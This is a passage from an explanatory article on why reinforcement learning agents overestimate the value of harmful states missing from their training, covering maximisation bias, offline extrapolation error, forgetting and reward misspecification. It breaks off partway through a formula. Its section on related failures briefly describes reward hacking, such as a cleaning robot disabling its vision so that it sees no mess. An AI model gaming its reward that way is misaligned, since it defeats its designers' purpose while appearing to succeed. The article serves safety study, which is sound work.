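# Reinforcement learning agents that enter harmful states they never saw in training

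## What it means for an agent to meet a state it never saw in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. These programs can fail badly in situations that their training did not include. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she trains its perception system to tell grass from dirt and writes a reward that favours quick routes and discourages driving on grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Its perception system has never processed a picture of lava, so its classification is meaningless. The reward depends on that classification and is therefore arbitrary, so the robot may drive into the lava.

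The robot works normally until it reaches the lava. Its program picks the route with the highest estimated reward, as it did on every lawn, but the estimate for one stretch of that route is not based on any data.

### States, actions and values

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices, here the robot's controller. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, as the model of its environment describes it, such as the robot's position and the terrain around it. An *action* is a move open to the agent, such as driving one square north. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Researchers usually model all this as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

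The agent aims for a high total reward over time, and most methods *discount* later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ^k, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting makes a short route to a reward worth more than a long one, and it keeps the total finite in tasks with no natural end.

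The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. Under the best policy, V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s.

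Suppose Alice's robot earns 10 for moving onto the target, −1 for moving onto a dirt square and −2 for moving onto grass, with γ = 0.9. A dirt square next to the target is worth 10, because one move collects the reward and ends the run. The dirt square before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the one before that −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Values spread backwards from the target, and the robot finds its way by always choosing the move with the highest Q.

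The agent starts training without these numbers. After each action, it receives a reward and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards that reward plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. That value is also an estimate, so the agent is updating one estimate from another, which researchers call *bootstrapping*.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would learn little about the alternatives. Agents therefore need *exploration*, which means taking actions to learn what they do, even when they do not look best. In the simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Other methods add a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom tried. One common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier tries, which is 1 after one try and 0.1 after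 a hundred.

All of this happens during training, often in a simulator or on a test field. In deployment, the agent does the job its designers built it for. Many systems stop learning at that point and run the finished policy unchanged. An agent that keeps learning could in principle correct a bad estimate, but only after entering the state, which is too late if the state is lava.

### Why a neural network returns a number for lava

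The simplest agents keep their Q estimates in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. The programmer fills the table with a starting number, often zero, and an entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. For a square the robot never entered, the table still holds the starting number, which carries no information about the square. That number can still affect what the robot does. If every move brings a penalty and no reward has yet offset it, the entries for actions the robot has tried fall below zero, and an untried action still at zero has the highest score in its row. If nobody listed lava among the states, the table has no row for it and the lookup fails, which at least makes the gap visible.

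Tables become impractical with many states. Backgammon has about 10^20 positions, and a camera can produce far more distinct images. Designers therefore use *function approximation*, in which a model, usually a neural network, computes a value from a description of the state. The network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are states, so an update for one state also changes the output for many others. This lets experience on one lawn carry over to a similar lawn. The network also returns a number for any input of the right format, including a picture of lava, and that number doesn't indicate how many training examples, if any, support it.

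A network's output for an unfamiliar input depends on the network and on how the input is unfamiliar. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the behaviour of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and applies one straight-line formula within each. The outermost regions have no far edge, so their formulas continue indefinitely. In one of the paper's tests, a network of ten units learned the curve x² between −1 and 4 with a largest error of 0.27. Past the end of its data, a network like this can only follow a line. If that line continues from the curve at x = 4 with the same slope, 8, the output at x = 10 is 64, while the true value is 100. For a harm that grows with the square of x, so that the curve is −x², the output is −64 instead of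 −100, which is an *overestimate* of the reward the agent would go on to receive.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks given high-dimensional inputs such as photographs and text tend to produce outputs closer to a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. Across the eight datasets they tested, this constant was often near the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. For a network that minimises squared error, that answer is the average of the training targets. The researchers attribute the effect to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller activations in the later layers, which leaves the network's fixed bias terms to dominate the output. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Their experiments covered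 prediction from images and text, not agents acting in an environment, so value and reward networks may behave the same way, but the results don't establish that they do.

Suppose Alice's robot stands on a square with lava directly ahead and the target just beyond. It can also reach the target by a detour over three dirt squares, which the Bellman equation values at −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. The direct route is worth r + 0.9 × 10, where r is the reward that a network trained on pictures of Alice's terrain predicts for lava. The robot therefore drives into the lava whenever r is higher than −4.42. Alice's training data contained no reward below −2, so if the network predicts the training average for lava, the robot will drive in every time. A network that extrapolates along a straight line might predict a reward below −4.42, and the robot would then take the detour, but only by luck.

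### Unvisited and absent states

An agent can lack data on a state for two reasons. The state may be *unvisited*, meaning the agent could have reached it during training but never did, or *absent*, meaning it did not exist in the training environment. If Alice's test field has a far corner that the robot ignored because it soon found a short path elsewhere, that corner is unvisited, while lava is absent because the field has none.

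*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the distinction. It defines a state as *reachable* if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training, as with an unvisited state, and *unreachable* if no policy does, as with an absent one. More exploration can provide data on unvisited states, at whatever risk the visit carries, but not on absent ones. The robot could drive over every square of the test field a thousand times without collecting a reading from lava. For absent states, either the designer changes the training environment or the agent has to cope without data.

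States absent from training can look ordinary. Weltevrede and colleagues study agents that train on a fixed set of variants of an environment, called *contexts*, and then face new ones with no further learning. One of their environments, Four Rooms, is a small grid of four connected rooms in which the context sets the starting square, the goal and the positions of the doorways. The agent receives a picture of the whole grid, so the doorways are part of every state. If a test layout has its doorways where no training layout had them, every state in it is absent from training, even when the agent stands on a square it has crossed many times. A new starting square in a familiar layout with a familiar goal is a much smaller change, because the agent could have reached that state during training.

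Whether a state counts as new also depends on the description that reaches the policy. Suppose Alice's classifier has only the labels grass, dirt and target. It must give lava one of these labels, so the policy receives a state that looks ordinary even though the camera image was unlike anything in training.

### Designed and intended reward

The *designed reward* is the function that Alice wrote down or trained, and the agent maximises it. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it the proxy reward.) The *intended reward* is the function that would express what she wants in every state, including states she never thought of. The two can agree on grass, dirt and target. They differ on lava, where the intended reward might be −100 while the designed reward is whatever the perception system happens to produce. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a reward that penalised lava would have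 led to the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free ground, so watching the robot there could not have exposed the omission.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds, each with two functions. One gives the agent its rewards, and the researchers use the other, which the agent cannot observe, to score its behaviour. The two functions differ in only some of the worlds, and the agent can do badly even where they are identical.

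Suppose Alice had remembered lava and written a penalty of −100 into her robot's program, but still trained the robot on a field without lava. An agent that learns its values purely from experience receives rewards only for what it actually does, so the penalty would never enter an update and the finished policy would be the same as before. An agent that plans by computing the designed reward of the squares ahead before it moves could use the penalty, provided that its perception system recognised lava. A dangerous overestimate can therefore arise in the reward function or in the values that the agent learns from a good one.

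### Three established names for related failures

A *negative side effect* is harm an agent causes while pursuing its task, by affecting something its designed reward ignores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. *Reward hacking* means earning high designed reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in deployment, as when a robot that learned to clean in an office uses the same methods on a factory floor.

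Researchers have filed the lava case under more than one of these headings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the drive into the lava a negative side effect of a misspecified reward. They say one version of their simulated terrain also allows reward hacking, and they describe the remedy they tested there as a way to avoid distributional shift. Leike and colleagues also have a lava world, in which the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge, but they list it under distributional shift alone. Their reward function is correct, and the test map differs from the training map only in the position of the bridge, which moves by one cell. The labels differ partly because the agent in this second case trains beside lava, whereas Alice's robot first meets it in deployment.

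Researchers trying to keep the robot out of the lava have focused on four broad questions. Some think the designed reward is at fault and ask what the designer left out. Others ask what value an agent should give to a state it has no data on, and answer that the value should be low. Advocates of limited exploration ask which unknown states an agent may enter in order to learn, and permit those from which it can recover. A fourth group asks how an agent can recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, so that it can stop and ask for help.

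## Why agents overestimate states they have not visited

An agent that overestimates a state has a reason to visit it. If the visit earns less than the estimate, the next update lowers the estimate, and enough visits should remove the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimates can even help, because they lead the agent to collect data where its value estimates are wrong. An agent that explored for a long time should therefore have few overestimates left at deployment, at least among the states it could have reached.

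To correct an overestimate, the agent has to reach the state and visit it often enough to see what can happen there. Each update has to move the estimate towards the truth, and later updates must not undo the correction. Alice's robot fails the first of these conditions because its training field has no lava to reach. But researchers have found failures at every stage, some of them in agents that explored very widely.

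### Optimism left over from exploration

Some agents overestimate unknown states by design. A well-known example is *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), in which the agent keeps a complete model of its environment, which may be wrong, and follows the policy that would be best if the model were right. At the start, every action in every state of the model returns the largest possible reward. The agent then corrects the model from what it observes.

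An agent without a model can get the same effect from *optimistic initial values*. The programmer fills the Q table with a number at least as high as any true value. If r_max is the largest reward the agent can earn in one step, a safe choice is

Q_max = r_max / (1 − γ)

which is the discounted total of earning r_max for ever. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, Q_max is 10.

Suppose such an agent has found a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent also knows that stepping through a nearby door gives no reward, but it has never acted in the room behind it, so its estimate for the room is still the initial value of 10. It therefore values stepping through at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaves the loop. If the room contains a pit and the agent falls in during training, the run ends, the simulator resets, and the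 estimate for the room drops, but there is no reset in deployment.

An agent can stay optimistic about unvisited states however long it trains, because discounting limits how far optimism can draw it. Suppose each training run lasts a fixed number of steps and begins on the loop. In one run, the agent follows an unpaid corridor and time runs out when it is seven steps in. On the next run, the unexplored end of the corridor looks worth 10 × 0.9^7 = 4.78, which is less than the 5 from the loop. (Had the first run ended one step earlier, the corridor would have looked worth 5.31 and the agent would have gone back.) Unless a random action takes the agent back, it never returns, and the end of the corridor keeps its value of 10. If the agent is then deployed two steps from that unexplored end, going there looks worth 10 × 0.9^2 = 8.1.

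Neural networks complicate this. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, point out that a network with optimistic starting values soon loses them, because updates on visited states also pull down the output for unvisited ones. To keep the optimism in place, they mix the network's estimate with Q_max:

Q⁺(s, a) = κ · Q(s, a) + (1 − κ) · Q_max

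Here κ (kappa) measures how well the agent knows the action in that state. It equals 1 for a state-action pair the agent has tried, and falls towards 0 with distance from the nearest pair it has tried. At a distance called the length scale, κ is 0.5, so a learned estimate of 5 becomes 7.5. At three times that distance, κ is 0.1 and the same estimate becomes 9.5. In a maze where the agent had to find a far corner, this method explored most of the maze within 1,000 runs, while the best rival method needed about 2,000 to cover a similar area.

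The added optimism disappears only when exploration is complete. A designer who stops exploration earlier could drop the Q_max term and deploy the policy on Q alone, but some optimism would remain because Lobel and colleagues use Q⁺ to compute Q's training targets. Q's estimates for visited states next to unvisited ones therefore already include some of that optimism.

Count-based bonuses leave a smaller overestimate. The agent trains on the environment's reward plus β times a bonus, where β is a scaling factor and the bonus shrinks as visits to a state accumulate. Plain counting fails with camera images because no state recurs exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proposed the *pseudo-count* instead. A density model assigns each state a probability based on the states the agent has met so far. If one more visit to a state raises its probability a great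 deal, the state was unfamiliar. Under the formula in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), a state whose probability doubles has a pseudo-count of 1 and a bonus of 1, while a state whose probability rises by a tenth has a pseudo-count of 10 and a bonus of 0.32.

Because the agent trains on the sum of reward and bonus, its values include the bonuses it expects to collect. A state with 900 visits has a bonus of 0.03, while one with four visits still has a bonus of 0.5. If training stops then, the resulting policy still favours the states it has visited least. Researchers accept this bias during training because optimism comes with mathematical guarantees on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but those guarantees don't cover a policy that is deployed partway through training.

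### Harms too rare to appear in a few visits

An agent can learn the result of an action from one try if the result is always the same, but if it varies, the agent can visit a state many times without seeing the outcome that matters. If a bridge collapses on 1% of crossings, the chance of 50 crossings without a collapse is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An agent needs about 300 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, and about 30,000 if the bridge collapses on only one in 10,000 crossings.

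Suppose an ordinary crossing gives a reward of 0.5 and a collapse gives −100. The true average is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.5, so the agent should stay off the bridge. After 50 crossings, six agents in ten have seen no collapse and estimate the value of crossing at 0.5. An agent that has seen exactly one collapse estimates it at −1.51, which is too low. The average estimate across all agents is correct, but most agents overestimate, and those agents keep using the bridge.

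Exploration bonuses are little help here. After N = 50 visits to the bridge, a bonus of 1/√N has shrunk to 0.14, so the bridge counts as familiar even though the agent has no data on the unseen state, the bridge's collapse.

### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The most common learning rule, Q-learning, adds an error of its own. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

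The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. This formula is correct if the Q estimates are accurate, but if they contain errors, the maximum tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated.

Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but Q-learning uses the largest of the ten as the value of the state, and the largest has an expected value of about 1.54.

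Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse the effect in Q-learning. They assumed that the errors are independent, that they spread evenly between −ε and ε, and that all n actions have the same true value. The average overestimate in the target is then

γ · ε · (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With γ = 0.9, ten actions and ε = 1, the bias is 0.74. The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values, as assumed here. It disappears if one action is so much better than the rest that the errors can't change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and a small one in board games, where few moves are good.

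In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on overestimation that covers errors from any source, random or not. If, again, all m actions in a state have the same true value, the errors sum to zero, and the average squared error is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions with an average squared error of 1, it is too high by at least one third.

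Bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier states. Suppose every state has ten actions, every reward is 0, and each estimate equals its target plus a fresh standard normal error. Every true value is then 0, but the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the first target averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. One step further back, the target averages 0.9 × (1.39 + 1.54), or about 2.63. The next is about 3.75, and the sequence levels off just under 14, so the agent would estimate a return of nearly 14 in a world without rewards. These assumptions are severe, because real errors shrink with data, neighbouring states share errors, and actions differ in value. But modest errors can still add up to a large one over a long chain of updates.

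Thrun and Schwartz observed overestimation in a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and -1 for a collision. No correct value could exceed 1, yet with one type of network the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets. Even with the function approximator that worked best on the task, learning failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98. Their worst-case analysis implies that, to learn a path of 60 steps with five actions at each step, the approximator's errors must stay below about 0.0094.

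A roulette experiment in *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows that overestimation can persist even after extensive experience. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average, and walking away is worth 0. The agent updated its estimate for every action 100,000 times, which is far more exploration than most agents get. With one common schedule for the size of the updates, Q-learning then valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A better schedule lowered the values to about $9.60, but they should have been negative. Tabular Q-learning does converge to the correct values in the limit, but an agent deployed after this much training would have kept betting.

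Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on separate experiences. It uses one set to choose the action that looks best in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. If the first set overestimates an action by chance, the second is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. In the roulette test, double Q-learning's estimates came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning's did. When actions differ in value, double Q-learning can underestimate the best action's value, because it sometimes chooses an inferior action using the first set and then uses the second set's estimate of that action's lower value.

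With a neural network or any other fitted function, overestimation is largest where data are missing. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the values of ten actions whose true values were identical. The samples were noise-free, but each action lacked samples at two neighbouring states, and this gap was in a different place for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched every sample but produced larger overestimates at the states between samples.

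"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" tests DQN, an agent that combines Q-learning with a deep network, on Atari video games. In the six games for which the paper plots value estimates, DQN's final estimates were well above what its policy earned. In two of these games, where the excess was extreme, scores fell when the overestimates began. The paper also tests a modified agent, Double DQN, which picks actions with the current network and values them with an older copy of it. Its estimates were much closer to the true values, and it scored higher on several games.

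The older copy of the network that Double DQN uses is not independent of the current one, however. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions on different samples of experience, with each supplying values for the other. The two functions shared every layer of the network except the output layer. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised the score in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation much further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved on Double DQN's score by 23%, compared with 31% for the shared network. A designer who tunes for score may therefore leave some of the bias in. These measurements come from states that the agents visited while playing, where they had plenty of data.

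Maximisation bias is harder to detect than deliberate optimism, which matters for safety. An optimistic agent gives high values to states it has marked as unknown, so a designer can find those states and lower their values. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that maximisation bias appears only after updates, in estimates that look settled.

### Bootstrapping from actions and states without data

In *offline* (or batch) reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and never explores. A hospital or car maker may use this method when it has years of records and doesn't want to let a half-trained program experiment. Because the agent can't try an action and see what happens, it has no way to correct an overestimate.

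Suppose Alice has only the records of a careful human driver who always steered around a ditch. On a square two moves from the destination, with a true value of 8, the network still estimates a value for driving into the ditch. If that estimate is 12, the training target uses it because it is the highest, and the estimated value of the previous square rises to −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8 instead of its true 6.2. The next update carries the error another square back. No record shows what happens after driving into the ditch, so none will lower the 12.

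Fujimoto and colleagues named this *extrapolation error* and designed three tests with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm in which one network estimates values and another learns to pick the actions with the highest estimates. In each test, one agent collected data and a second agent learned from that data without acting.

- In the first test, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with large random changes to its actions, so that the data would cover many situations.
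- In the second, both agents learned at the same time from the same data, and only the first could act.
- In the third, an expert agent that had finished training supplied a million steps of good behaviour.

The second agent did much worse than the collecting agent in every test, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The shared-data test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. Only the collecting agent could test its own overestimates by acting, and its values stayed stable. In the test with expert data, the second agent soon drifted to actions the expert had never taken, because the network gave them high values. Values were also highly unstable in the first test, even though its data was diverse.

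The researchers proved that, where each action has a fixed result, a policy's estimated values are free of this error if and only if the policy keeps to states and actions in the data. They built an algorithm that approximates this restriction. A network generates actions similar to those in the data, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. The algorithm matched or beat the policy that generated the data in the three tests, and in a fourth with noisy demonstrations. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on Atari games with data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of the restricted algorithm did best. Other methods, such as conservative Q-learning, let the agent consider any action but lower the estimated values of actions missing from the data.

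Another response is to let the agent practise in a simulator built from the records, where it can try the ditch and learn what happens. Researchers worried about errors in the simulator, so they penalised the agent for going where the simulator was uncertain. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these errors were the whole problem by replacing the learned simulator with a perfect one. If they were, the agents should have improved.

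The researchers used nine standard datasets for three simulated robots, with a score of 100 representing expert performance. On the Walker2d robot, the leading method's score fell from 87.7 to 7.2 with one dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 with another. The method lost at least 84% of its score on five of the nine datasets. The paper calls this complete failure, which is true of Walker2d but not of every robot, since two of the three HalfCheetah scores hardly changed.

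The cause is the length of the practice runs. Simulator errors build up over time, so these methods start each run from a recorded state and stop it after a small number of steps, k. Some states can be reached from the recorded states in k steps but no fewer, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states. The agent reaches them only as a run ends, so it never takes an action from them. Their values are therefore never updated directly, but they are still used in the targets for the states before them. As with the ditch, no experience can correct the network's estimates, and the maximum selects those that are too high. The old penalties had prevented this by accident, because a learned simulator is least certain far from the data, where most edge-of-reach states lie. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty falls to zero and no longer prevents the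 overestimation.

To check this, the researchers built a flat two-dimensional world with known rewards, in which practice runs lasted 10 steps and real runs lasted 30. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training. Then its policy began to aim at states and actions it had not tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached the edge. Its values then grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary spot on the edge. When the researchers corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, the agent learned the task. Those corrections affected 0.4% of the states in training, so a few states with no data had been enough to ruin the values of all the others.

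### Unfamiliar states after ordinary training

Agents that explore can also meet states for which they have no data. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the Atari game Amidar. The player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new segment and must avoid five enemies. They wrote their own copy of the game so they could edit its state. Their agent was a DQN that already included the double Q-learning correction.

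The researchers tested the agent on two kinds of state outside its usual path. *Off-policy* states can occur in the ordinary game, but the finished policy does not lead to them. To produce these states, the researchers let the agent take over from a human player or another trained agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game. *Unreachable* states cannot occur unless the game is changed. To produce these, the researchers removed some enemies, moved one enemy along its track, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments in advance, or started the player somewhere new. These changes are all small, and some make the game easier.

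From its normal starting position, the agent's value estimates had small errors centred on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated the value. Larger overestimates accompanied larger losses of reward, and the worst cases were the filled segments and the new starting positions. In those cases, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, although it brought the level closer to completion.

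It is less clear why the errors should all be overestimates. Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs for unfamiliar inputs drift towards a constant near the training average suggests one explanation. A trained agent does well most of the time, so a typical value is high, and a network that returns it for an unfamiliar state will usually overestimate. Part of the gap also comes from how the agent plays, since the estimate may be fair for a competent player while this agent earns much less. Amidar has no negative rewards, so the experiment shows agents that expect too many points. In a harmful state, the harm itself would add to the error.

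Starting each training game with 50 random actions gave the agent more varied experience, and it earned almost twice as much reward after human play and in all the edited games. Longer training without that variety slightly reduced its performance on unfamiliar states. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests why exploration might help even with states it cannot reach. An agent trained on a narrow set of states can learn to rely on coincidences, such as a background colour that happens to go with the right move. Training on more of the reachable states exposes the agent to cases where the coincidence doesn't hold, so the policy is less likely to depend on it when a new colour appears.

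### Forgetting dangers the agent has learned to avoid

An agent may also visit a harmful state, learn to avoid it and later forget what it learned. An agent that stores its values in a table keeps this knowledge, but in a network, updates for other states can overwrite it. As the agent gets better at avoiding a danger, it collects fewer examples of it. Many agents train on a store of recent experience, where new records replace old ones. If the store holds the last million steps and the agent has avoided a cliff for that long, it no longer trains on any examples of the cliff. The cliff's estimated value can then drift upwards until the agent tries it again.

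*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a very simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 with some random noise, and earns its height as a reward at every step. Going past 1.0 means falling off, which ends the game. A good player climbs close to the edge and steps back. DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right, and it kept falling off from time to time for as long as training continued. Rewards rise all the way to the edge, so a network that has lost its examples of falling will predict that they keep rising beyond it.

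A larger penalty for falling would not help, because the store discards the records of the penalty along with the rest. Lipton and colleagues added a second network, called a fear model. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program saves the last few states before it in a danger list and earlier states in a safe list. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each list and estimates the probability, F(s), that a catastrophe is near. The agent then subtracts λ · F(s′) from its learning target, where λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate counts. Because the danger list is permanent, half of the fear model's training examples always come from dangerous states.

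The penalty changes what the agent maximises, so it could make a good policy look bad, but there is a proven limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the agent's average reward falls by at most λ · ε. With λ = 40, as in the hill game, and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step.

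On the hill, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the result depended on how early the warning came. A warning only five steps ahead came too late for the agent to recover, so the researchers widened the range to 20. In the Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agent with a fear model lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it lost lives at about the same rate and used them to score more. Simply replaying old catastrophes more often did not improve on plain DQN.

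The method works only after at least one catastrophe of each kind has happened and someone has labeled it, which is acceptable in a simulator. The method protects an agent from repeating a mistake, but Alice's robot would still drive into its first patch of lava.

Because agents forget, it also matters when a designer stops training. A policy saved soon after the agent has experienced the danger will avoid the edge, but one saved 100,000 steps later may not, even if both have the same average score. An agent's full training history is therefore poor evidence of what its final network still encodes.

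### Maximising selects the overestimates

These errors do more harm than they would if an agent met them at random, because a policy that takes the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates. Suppose an agent can choose among 20 unfamiliar squares, all truly worth 0. It overestimates ten of them at 3 and underestimates the other ten at −3. It also has a safe option, which it correctly values at 2. Its average error on the squares is zero, but it will enter only squares it values at 3, and each time it will get 0 instead of the 2 it could have had.

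During training, the same preference filters out overestimates. The agent visits the ten overestimated squares, finds nothing, and lowers their values to 0. It never tries the other ten, so those stay at −3. An agent that has explored this way for a long time should have more underestimates than overestimates left among the states it could reach, as in the hopeful account at the start of this section. The filter fails where visits don't correct the estimate, as on the bridge or at the roulette table, and where the agent later forgets the correction. It also doesn't protect an agent deployed in a new environment, because no visit has corrected the agent's estimates for states that were absent from training.

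Sims and colleagues observed the selection directly. In their two-dimensional world, the agent's policy turned towards the edge-of-reach states over many rounds of training, because the highest values lay there. Testing such a policy on random states would understate the danger. If one unfamiliar state in a thousand has a large overestimate, a tester who samples at random will seldom find it, but a planner that compares thousands of routes will often choose one that leads there.

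Overestimating a state can also do more harm than underestimating it. A robot that underestimates a safe shortcut takes a longer path and loses a few points, but if it overestimates lava, Alice loses the robot. Having more options makes overestimation more likely. If the options have equal value and the estimates have independent standard normal errors, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten, and 2.51 with a hundred.

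## The view that the reward function left something out

Suppose Alice's robot has none of the estimation errors described so far. It has the correct value for every state, computed from the reward function she gave it, and it plans perfectly. If that function has no penalty for lava, the robot still drives in, because the route through the lava earns the most designed reward. Better learning would only make the robot maximise the wrong total more reliably, so researchers who take this view try to repair the reward or change how the agent interprets it.

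### Why designers leave things out

Alice can penalise lava only if she thinks of it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why designers miss harms like this. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, systems often run in places unlike the ones where designers tested them, and users differ in what they mind. One of the paper's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia. If nobody in the test homes slept on the floor, the designers had no reason to write a penalty for sucking in a sleeper's hair.

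The same survey has a case that fits this view less well. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and refused to move. The cars' objective of not hitting obstacles was the intended one, but they lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. The natural fix was to add that knowledge rather than change the objective, and the developers did so.

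Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger argument that the danger grows with the agent's ability. They compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first is a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The second is extremely capable and maximises a random reward function, so it does far more harm by rearranging the world to suit a goal unrelated to anything people value. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two agents' performance.

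They then prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based reward will end up below the threshold unless the reward carries a huge amount of information about the designer's preferences. A *k*-bit message conveys at most *k* bits of information, so the designer would have to supply an impractical number of labels, comparisons or lines of code. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives useful results. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and optimises almost perfectly, which Alice's robot does not. But her problem is a small version of the same one, because her reward function doesn't include the information that lava is bad.

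### Treating the designed reward as evidence

If Alice can't write a complete reward function, the robot could stop assuming that hers is complete. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version of this idea *inverse reward design*. The robot treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she intended, taking into account the environment she wrote it for. The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a reward function the better it produces the behaviour she wants *in the training environment*.

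In their model, a trajectory ξ (a path through the map) has a list of feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, dirt and lava. Its reward is w · φ(ξ), which means multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results. Alice intends the weights w\* but writes the weights w̃. If M̃ is the training environment, the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

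E is the average over the paths the robot takes in training when it follows w̃, so the formula scores the weights Alice wrote by how much *intended* reward they produce in training. The number β describes how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks weights at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best ones.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the intended weights:

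P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*)

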